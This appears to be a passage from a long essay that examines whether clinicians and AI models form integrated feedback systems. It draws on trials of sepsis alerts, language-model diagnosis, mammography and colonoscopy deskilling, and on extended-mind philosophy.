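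A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy could misread the situation even without retraining. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who does not, with ties counting as half. The example could also include another 100 patients with a lower score. The model never flags them, and 10 of them deteriorate. Before anyone acts on the alerts, 50 of the 200 patients deteriorate and the AUC is 0.70. With early treatment for the flagged group, only 30 deteriorate, but the AUC drops to 0.60 because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. When the retrained model stops flagging anyone, the AUC returns to 0.70 and the number of patients who deteriorate returns to 50.

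van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen in general. They assume a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and now decides according to a model with one yes-or-no feature. If it used to treat no one and now treats high-risk patients, a fall in the AUC means that the model helped, and a rise means that it did harm. They also prove that a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. The match can persist only if treatment stayed the same, or changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

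An earlier version of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), mentions a widely used sepsis model that did badly in external validation. Such a result could mean that the model works poorly in new hospitals, but it could also arise partly because doctors acted on the alerts and prevented some of the predicted outcomes. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figures alone.

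### Predictions that make themselves true

Van Amsterdam and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite case, in which a model does harm and its accuracy holds up or improves. In their example, a medical centre wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped. These patients die sooner than before, the gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC goes up. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it.

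Retraining can make this worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so he does not get ECMO and dies. Other patients like him die for the same reason, and after retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. Even if ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would never find out whether it could now save such patients.

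A prophecy can also be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome to match the prediction, from "operative" ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. If the ECMO patient had been certain to die with or without the machine, the prediction would have been operative. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't tell from them whether the refusal caused his death, and retraining a model on them wouldn't reveal it either.

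Perdomo and colleagues use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a forecast that oil will become more expensive can start a rush to buy and so raise the price, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the rain. According to the 2023 version of van Amsterdam and colleagues' paper, Perdomo and colleagues study models that are repeatedly deployed and retrained, and ask when their performance becomes stable or optimal. A model is stable if it still best fits the data that its use produces.

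In the sepsis example with a 30% threshold, neither estimate is stable, since each leads to data that support the other. In the ECMO example, 0% is stable, but a higher figure might be stable as well. Suppose newer machines would save 25% of these patients. If the model had predicted 25%, they would have received ECMO, a quarter of them would have survived, and retraining would have confirmed the estimate. The starting prediction would then determine whether the estimate stayed at 0% or 25%, and so whether these patients received ECMO.

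*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses one partial remedy, which is to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the sepsis example, this would keep the estimate closer to 40% but leave the developer with less data. Another is to predict what would happen under each treatment, so that the model reports a risk of 40% without early treatment and 20% with it. The model could then keep recommending treatment however many patients it had already helped. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where it is feasible, but note that it ideally needs data from randomised trials and otherwise depends on strong assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

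### How a user's judgement shifts

A model can also change how its user judges later patients, including those she doesn't consult it about. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an account from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who assessed kidney ultrasounds and also oversaw a model that assessed them. The model was in a silent trial, so its output was not supposed to inform care, but Rickard began to anticipate its predictions. Over three years, she went from sending 80% of children with a particular kidney condition for an invasive scan to sending 58%. Her colleagues attribute the change to the model, but she is only one clinician, there was no comparison group, and three more years of experience might explain some of the change.

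Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the effect of biased AI in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers labeled arrays "more sad" 65% of the time.

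The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias added, its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every array as more sad. The random labels had no other pattern to learn, so the best way to predict them was to always choose the slightly more common answer.

A new group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. On each trial with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs, which they did in 33% of the cases where the two disagreed. More importantly for feedback, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone, 56.3% during the interaction, and 61.4% in its last block of trials. Answers did not shift significantly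 in a parallel experiment with people in place of the network.

Interaction with AI can also improve people's judgement. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. When they worked with an algorithm that overestimated the percentage, their own estimates drifted upwards. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

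Glickman and Sharot describe their findings as a feedback loop, but in the face experiment, the bias passed only once from the first group to the network, and then to the second group. Nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers, so its output never came back to it as input.

How much the AI label matters is uncertain. In the face experiment, people who believed the network was another person picked up less of its bias, so the label seemed to matter. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that supposedly came from either a human or an AI. The label did not affect their accuracy or how consistently they classified the faces. That study measured how people used the guidance during the task, whereas Glickman and Sharot measured a gradual change in people's own answers,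 so the two results may not conflict.

People may keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Students who had no information about its accuracy misclassified 29% of these samples while using it. After the researchers switched it off, these students still misclassified 19% of them, compared with 3% of the equally difficult samples with the colours reversed.

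Other students had read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. They made errors on 13% of the same samples with the AI and 7% without it. The warning clearly helped while the AI was on, but once the AI was off, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who had the AI and a general warning still made more errors than students who worked without AI.

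Users can also change in ways that don't show in their overall accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who saw AI recommendations became more willing to give a positive answer, and that their threshold kept shifting over time, while their performance stayed the same. A doctor affected in this way might diagnose sepsis on weaker evidence, catching more cases but also raising more false alarms. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI in conversation rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, with no measurable change in their independent thinking. That increase is harder to interpret, since people may agree more with an AI simply because they find it is usually right.

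The feedback in these experiments can be described as a control loop inside the person. The user sees the difference between the model's answer and her own judgement, and her next judgement moves some way towards the model's answer, which acts as the reference value. Reducing the difference brings her closer to the truth if the model is accurate and takes her further from it if the model is biased.

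But the model itself may not change. An algorithm that gives fixed answers can shift a person's judgement for years without receiving anything back from her. The feedback criterion requires the artificial component to rely on feedback, and here only the person does. This loop satisfies the criterion only if her changed judgement also reaches the model, for instance through new patient data or retraining.

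### Corrective and amplifying feedback

If each trip round a feedback loop multiplies a deviation by a factor *g*, the feedback is corrective when *g* is between 0 and 1, because the deviation shrinks, and amplifying when *g* is greater than 1, because it grows. In the face experiment, the first group's bias was about 3 points, and the group that worked with the network had an average bias of about 6, so *g* was roughly 2. In the version with only people, *g* was roughly 0.5. These are crude estimates from one pass, and the bias could not keep growing for ever, because the share of faces called sad cannot exceed 100%.

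Amplification is often harmful in a hospital, as in the ECMO example, but corrective feedback can also do harm. Balcarcel and colleagues classify the model that is a victim of its own success as negative feedback, the engineers' term for corrective feedback. The retrained sepsis model fits this description, since a high risk estimate leads to data that lower later estimates, and a low one leads to data that raise them. But retraining corrects the difference between predicted and recorded risk, while the hospital wants fewer patients to deteriorate. Retraining also takes months or years to act, whereas a thermostat checks the room again within minutes.

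*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) offers a way to describe this fault. It treats the person and the machine as two coupled control loops working on one task. Each loop has an input function that forms a picture of the current situation, a reference function that holds the goals and methods for judging it, and an output function that acts on the difference between the two. For the sepsis alert, the machine's input is the patient's record, its reference is its trained model and alert threshold, and its output is the alert. The doctor's input also includes what she sees at the bedside, her reference is her idea of which patients need antibiotics, and her output is the treatment.

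Schrills and Franke name three qualities of a good coupling. "Input adequacy" means that the person and the system together have enough correct information. "Reference consonance" means that their goals and methods are compatible, though not necessarily identical. "Output operativity" means that each can act in a way that helps with the task. If one of these is lacking, another feedback loop can correct it. A doctor who notices that the record lacks a recent operation can add it, much as the user of an insulin pump enters a meal. Adding patient data at the bedside would not fix the problem with the retrained sepsis model, which is one of reference consonance. The model's low estimate fits the records well but conflicts with the doctor's aim of treating patients who would otherwise deteriorate.

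Schrills and Franke present the model as a conceptual framework and a guide for design, and say that its predictions still need testing, so it does not establish that any particular tool closes a loop. They use "integration" to mean the best possible coupling of human and machine information processing. In this sense, a doctor could be integrated with software that runs in another building, but an alert that she reads once and cannot answer would be a poor example of integration.

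Clynes and Kline had only corrective feedback in mind, since their cyborg was a homeostatic system. The encyclopedic definition covers both corrective and reinforcing feedback. A doctor and a chatbot that keep reinforcing each other's wrong diagnosis form a closed loop, just as a heart and its pacemaker do. The feedback criterion can exclude them only if they are not integrated or if the chatbot does not improve the doctor's abilities.

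## Whether the pairing restores or enhances human ability

To meet the last condition of the feedback criterion, a doctor who forms a closed loop with a model must also have regained a lost function or have enhanced abilities. For a medical device, the natural test is to compare the same person with and without it. But a diagnostic model, unlike a pacemaker, can attempt the task by itself, so we could also compare the doctor-model pair with the model alone.

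### Three baselines

Suppose a doctor alone gets a share *H* of cases right, a model alone gets *M*, and the doctor deciding with the model's help gets *P*. We can compare *P* with *H*, with *M*, or with the higher of the two. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the result "human augmentation" when *P* is higher than *H*, and "human–AI synergy" when *P* is higher than both *H* and *M*.

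Augmentation can easily occur without synergy. Suppose the doctor and the model each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 62 of them, only the doctor is right about 8, only the model is right about 23, and both are wrong about 7. So *H* is 70 and *M* is 85. After seeing the model's answers, the doctor accepts 15 of the 23 that only the model got right and keeps her own answer for 6 of the 8 that only she got right. If nothing else changes, *P* is 62 + 15 + 6 = 83.

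Compared with working alone, she has corrected 15 of her errors and given up 2 correct answers:

*P* − *H* = 15 − 2 = 13

Compared with the model, she has caught 6 of its errors and rejected 8 of its correct answers:

*P* − *M* = 6 − 8 = −2

She could have reached 93 if she had known whom to believe each time they disagreed. She would have reached 85 by accepting everything.

If we judge the model as we judged the devices, "enhanced" requires only that *P* be higher than *H*. Suppose the developer releases a better model, *M* rises to 95, and the doctor's results with it rise from 83 to 88. She is now further behind the model, and so further from synergy, but it would be odd to call her abilities less enhanced. The comparison with *M* still matters to a hospital, because it shows whether the doctor's involvement improves the decisions or makes them worse.

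### Pooled results

The 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), compared with 0.64 in the earlier analysis. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people.

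Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, the pairs fell short of the better performer by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), compared with 0.23 in the earlier analysis. Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the baseline is the higher of two measured averages, and chance makes it slightly too high when the person and the AI are about equally good.

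Pairs improved more on people working alone when the AI was the stronger of the two. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), describing the 2024 meta-analysis, reports that pairs did better than either alone when the person was the stronger one. These findings are compatible, because a model far better than the doctor can correct many of her errors but makes few for her to catch.

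Results varied greatly between experiments. Reported gains over people alone tended to be larger in small experiments, possibly because some with disappointing results were never published. Vaccaro and colleagues also combined measures as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality. The average is therefore weak evidence about any particular product.

The findings are still some guide to how analysts would perform, because the papers cover fields besides medicine. On decision tasks, AI alone did significantly better than people alone, while on creative tasks they performed about equally. An analyst who asks a language model to help judge whether a payment is fraudulent will therefore probably do better than she would alone, but worse than the model would alone. This is an extrapolation, and it doesn't extend to ordinary fraud scores, because the analysis excluded simple predictive models.

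Synergy may have been lacking partly because participants seldom had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found that most did not tell participants whether their decisions were right. Those that did showed somewhat higher synergy, though the evidence was tentative. If this holds up, feedback about outcomes would help produce the benefit that the criterion requires.

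Reviews limited to medicine have reached similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely achieves full complementarity. The combination worked better when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time.

In a *JAMA* essay of August 2026, which Medical Economics summarises, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors use such results to argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. Most of their medical evidence comes from simulated cases, as they acknowledge, and two of the four have financial interests in medical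 AI. Even if they are right, a doctor could still perform much better with AI than without it, and so be enhanced despite being the weaker partner.

The model's errors may also differ from the doctor's, so combining their answers can be more accurate than using either alone. A study involving the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found this for groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The study used written cases, and pooling diagnoses is different from showing a doctor the model's answer and letting her decide. A pooled diagnosis may be correct even if none of the doctors has become better at diagnosis.

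### Doctors with language models

In a 2024 randomised trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that physicians who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not show augmentation. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, much higher than the physicians who had access to it.

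In another trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case.

The design of the system seems to matter as well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring as Goh's trial, but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's, point out agreements and disagreements, and criticise both. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Clinicians who saw it first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians'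 scores.

So both groups achieved augmentation but not synergy. In the group that saw the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. As in the example with 100 patients, the group corrected some errors but lost some good answers.

Even how a model presents its answer can matter. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard output were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than a control group (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8). Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither format by itself showed a clear benefit.

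A pooled analysis of the clinical trials is not much more definite. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could combine only two studies that scored diagnosis and management together. The average gain was 4.9 points, but they calculated that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

Studies that use written cases also don't show whether patients benefit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a GPT-4o-based system that read their notes as they typed and offered advice. Officers with the system were more likely to record a diagnosis and treatment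 plan that expert reviewers judged appropriate, and the odds were 71% higher for treatment plans.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were rarer than expected, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which OpenAI staff co-wrote, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

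The Kenyan trial had no group in which the model decided alone, but it may help explain why a pair might fall short. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' choice unjustified in 72% of cases. The officers therefore probably rejected many answers that only the model got right.

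All four trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, so current models would probably score higher on their own. It is harder to predict whether doctors using them would also score higher, because Goh's trial shows that a better model does not necessarily make its user better.

### Screening for breast cancer

The MASAI trial in Sweden, the largest trial considered here, compared two ways of reading the mammograms of almost 106,000 women. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

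*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women (the specificity). The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's requirement that AI be no more than 20% worse but does not establish that AI lowers the rate. AI also reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%.

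This is good evidence that the screening programme improved, but it's less clear that any radiologist did. The trial compared a programme with two readers to one that combined software with one or two readers. Some of the gain may come from the software's marks, which could help a radiologist notice a cancer she would otherwise have missed. Some may come from sending high-risk mammograms to two readers, which allocates work better without changing what either reader can see. The trial does not separate these effects, so it does not show how *P* compares with *H* for an individual radiologist. It also had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it does not show how *P* compares with *M*.

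### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Computer-aided detection in colonoscopy is a more direct test, since one doctor examines the patient while software marks possible polyps on her screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer, and the usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by helping doctors find small adenomas.

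Regular use of AI may also affect how well doctors perform without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. Among the 19 doctors, all experienced, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

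Omer Ahmad described this as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a comment reported by The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. But Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The study did not randomise doctors or patients, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. A physician quoted by The Hospitalist said that his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset, though he still regarded the result as a signal. He is probably right about individual doctors, who performed only about 76 of these examinations each on average, but chance is less likely to explain the pooled drop.

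Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no better or worse than the rate before the software was introduced. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change.

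The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But their study also had no comparison group. The less experienced doctors' last phase came about two years after they joined, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Some of them did very few examinations in that phase.

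Training with AI may even make a doctor better at working without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software performed better unaided than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain this.

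### What a loss on removal shows

If a doctor gets worse when someone switches off her software, she depends on it. It does not follow that the software enhanced her. Let *u*₀ be her detection rate without the software before she ever used it, *a* her rate with it, and *u*₁ her rate without it afterwards. The loss on removal is then

*a* − *u*₁ = (*a* − *u*₀) + (*u*₀ − *u*₁)

The first bracket is the enhancement and the second is the skill she has lost. In Poland, *u*₀ was about 28% and *u*₁ about 22%. If *a* were 34%, the doctors' rate would fall 12 points when the software was switched off, and 6 of those points would be enhancement. If *a* were 28%, their rate would fall 6 points, although they would have gained nothing by using the software.

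This dependence resembles that of someone with a prosthetic leg, who can't walk when he takes it off. But he lost his leg before he got the prosthesis, while the doctors may have lost some of their skill because of the software. If we compared how they perform with the software to how they now perform without it, a tool could meet the fifth condition by restoring ability that it had taken away.

The person's performance with the tool should therefore be compared with how she would perform if she had never used it. Trials do not always measure this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that doctors' unaided performance may have fallen after exposure to AI, which would exaggerate the software's apparent benefit in later comparisons.

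### Whether the ability belongs to the person

Someone might object that these studies measure the result of a task and not a person's ability. If a screening programme finds more cancers because software marks them, the programme has improved, but the radiologist's eyesight and knowledge are the same as before.

However, we also judge prostheses by what people can do while using them. A pacemaker does not cure the heart's conduction system, and a prosthetic blade does not regrow a runner's leg, but we still say that the people who use them have regained a function. If the gain had to last after the device was removed, the criterion would exclude all of these devices. A gain that does last is closer to ordinary learning. If the Polish trainees became better doctors by training with AI, they benefited much as they might have from a good textbook.

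The comparison with prostheses is limited because a machine can improve a person's results without improving her ability. A runner with a blade still does the running, but a passenger who crosses town faster by taxi than on foot hasn't become a better runner. In the example with 100 patients, the doctor would get 85 right by accepting every answer from the model, compared with 83 when she thinks about the answers. A receptionist who copied out the model's answers would also get 85, so that score would measure the model's ability to diagnose, not the doctor's or the receptionist's.

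A pacemaker patient's heartbeat is a function of his own body even though he does not consciously contribute to it, but a diagnosis is the doctor's own only if her judgement plays some part in reaching it. This requirement is an inference from the word "abilities", and it makes the fifth condition somewhat stricter than *P* > *H*. The doctor does not have to outperform the model, but she must do better with it than she would have done without it, and she must do so by exercising the ability in question.

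A colonoscopist meets this requirement because she steers the instrument, examines the tissue and decides whether a marked spot is a polyp. A radiologist who inspects a marked area also meets it, but one whose programme only sends her different mammograms does not, even if the programme finds more cancers.

### Which settings meet the condition

The table applies this reading to the main trials.

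| Setting | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Ability enhanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced colonoscopists, Norway | 31.9% of examinations found a polyp | 39.5% | Not applicable | Yes, during use |
| Experienced colonoscopists, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not applicable | No |
| Diagnosis of written cases, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | Not shown |
| Diagnosis of written cases, collaborative GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% | Yes, on written cases |
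| Primary care, Kenya | 2.0% treatment failure | 2.2% | Not tested | Yes for treatment plans, not shown for patients' recovery |
| Mammography, Sweden | 73.8% of cancers detected | 80.5% | Not tested | Yes for the programme, unclear for each radiologist |

The benefit of a sepsis alert to a doctor is less certain. The mortality figures compare fast with slow responses to the same software, so they do not show how clinicians would have done without it. The randomised project that also notified a pharmacist is better evidence, but it showed only that the hospital gave antibiotics sooner, not that doctors became better at recognising sepsis.

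## When a feedback loop makes two parts one system

A doctor can exchange feedback with a model and decide better because of it, and the model may still not be integrated with her, as the third condition of the feedback criterion requires. The model runs on a computer somewhere else in the hospital, so if anything integrates the two, it is presumably the feedback itself. The argument would go like this:

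1. The doctor and the model exchange feedback.
2. Two parts that exchange feedback form one system.
3. So the doctor and the model form one system.
4. So the model is part of the doctor.

This argument is a reconstruction, but philosophers debating whether thinking can take place partly outside the head have defended versions of each step. *An Algorithmic Metaphysics of Self-Patterns* gives a similar reconstruction of the case that thinking can, starting from a thought process that depends on and interacts with an outside resource.

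Even if a doctor and an AI form one system, a further argument is needed to show that the AI is part of the doctor. A nurse who adjusts a patient's infusion by hand forms a closed loop with the patient, but nobody would call the patient part of the nurse. At most, both are parts of a larger system. The argument would have to show that the system formed by the doctor and the AI is an extension of the doctor herself, and not just a system that contains her.

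### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. It cites measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant rotated shapes as fast as the computer, we would readily call its work part of the player's thinking, so we need a reason to deny this of the on-screen rotation. Being outside the skull can't be the reason, because whether that matters is the point in dispute. Under their more general "parity principle", a part of the world is part of the thinking if it does something that we would unhesitatingly count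 as thinking had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers' best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook plays the role in his life that memory plays in hers. If he had mistakenly written 51st Street, he would have gone there instead, even if his brain were exactly the same.

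Clark and Chalmers don't count every notebook as holding its owner's beliefs, and they point to four features of Otto's. He rarely acts without consulting it when its information is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he accepts it automatically. He also accepted the information at some time in the past and wrote it down for that reason, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this feature is necessary. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly the word "belief" applies, and they think some cases have no definite answer.

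Feedback enters "The Extended Mind" through the idea of a "coupled system", a person and an object linked by two-way interaction. Otto and his notebook meet this condition modestly, since what he writes changes what he later reads, and what he reads changes where he walks. The paper adds that removing the object lowers the person's competence, as removing part of the brain would. That is true, but it is weak evidence that the object is part of the person's thinking. A surgeon also operates worse when a power cut puts out her lamp, although the lamp was never part of her thinking.

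The parity principle supports counting the sepsis software as part of the doctor's thinking. If part of her brain combined laboratory results and vital signs into a sense that a patient was in danger, we would call that clinical judgement. The other conditions support this less. She can consult the software easily enough on the ward, but clinicians leave many alerts unconfirmed, so they hardly accept them automatically. No doctor has accepted a new patient's score in the past, either.

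*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar verdict on large language models. It argues that teams of people and AI go wrong mainly by accepting the AI's answers automatically, so a person who uses a model well checks its answers, and the model is "consulted, not extended". Under the 1998 conditions, then, a doctor who believed every alert would have a better claim to an extended mind than a colleague who examined patients first, even if believing every alert made oversight worse.

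### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa call it the "coupling-constitution fallacy" to infer from causal influence between two things (coupling) that one is part of the other (constitution). Markič (2017), in *Extended Cognition*, quotes their example of the nerve cells that lead to a muscle. When these cells release a chemical signal, the muscle contracts, but the cells are not part of the muscle, and the release of the signal is not part of the contraction. In the same way, an alert may cause a doctor to think of sepsis without being part of her thinking.

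In this example, the influence runs only from nerve to muscle, so a defender of extended minds could reply that two-way coupling is different. But real muscles do send signals back, through stretch sensors that help the nervous system adjust the next contraction. Physiologists treat the resulting loop of nerve, muscle and sensors as one system, a reflex. The nerve is part of the reflex but still not part of the muscle. The extended example is consistent with the idea that feedback can make two parts into one system, but it counts against the idea that one part thereby becomes part of the other.

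Adams and Aizawa also ask what makes a process thinking, since telephones and hard disks process information too. They suggest that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while written words and numbers get theirs from the people who use them. By that standard, the figure in a sepsis alert is not a thought, because it means a high risk only if developers and doctors agree that it does. They also suggest that thinking consists of particular kinds of processing found in the brain. Markič objects that a definition that admits only brain processes assumes the answer, but she agrees that defenders of extended minds need to offer an alternative.

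Rupert holds that thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on tools outside it. Philosophers call this "embedded" cognition, as opposed to "extended" cognition. The two views hardly differ about what anyone would observe. On both, the doctor may recognise more cases with the software, reason differently because of it, and do worse when someone switches it off. But Rupert keeps the traditional unit of study, the individual organism, and asks how it uses its surroundings, while supporters of extended cognition study the organism and parts of its surroundings as a single unit.

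*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that philosophers have disagreed since the earliest replies to Clark and Chalmers about when something coupled to a person's thinking counts as part of it. It argues that an institution that disrupts a system people reason with owes them a justification even if the system only supports their thinking. The distinction matters more for the feedback criterion, because "integrated" suggests a closer relation than dependence. Nearly everything a doctor does in a hospital depends on electricity, but we wouldn't usually call the doctor and the power supply one integrated system.

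### Palermos's two premises

Clark and Chalmers's argument also seems to count too much as part of the mind, a problem that philosophers call "cognitive bloat". *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality* gives the example of an internet user, whose mental states could, by the same argument, be spread over the whole web.

Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, tries to answer both this worry and the charge of fallacy with a stricter requirement. An object is part of a person's cognitive system if, and only if, the two interact continuously. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* gives the usual name for this, "continuous reciprocal causation", and defines it as a system affecting another while the other's activity affects it. Markič quotes the two premises from which Palermos argues that such a pair is a system in its own right:

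- The interaction produces properties that belong to the coupled system as a whole and not to either part alone.
- Ongoing feedback makes the two so dependent on each other that we can't divide the process into distinct inputs and outputs passing between them.

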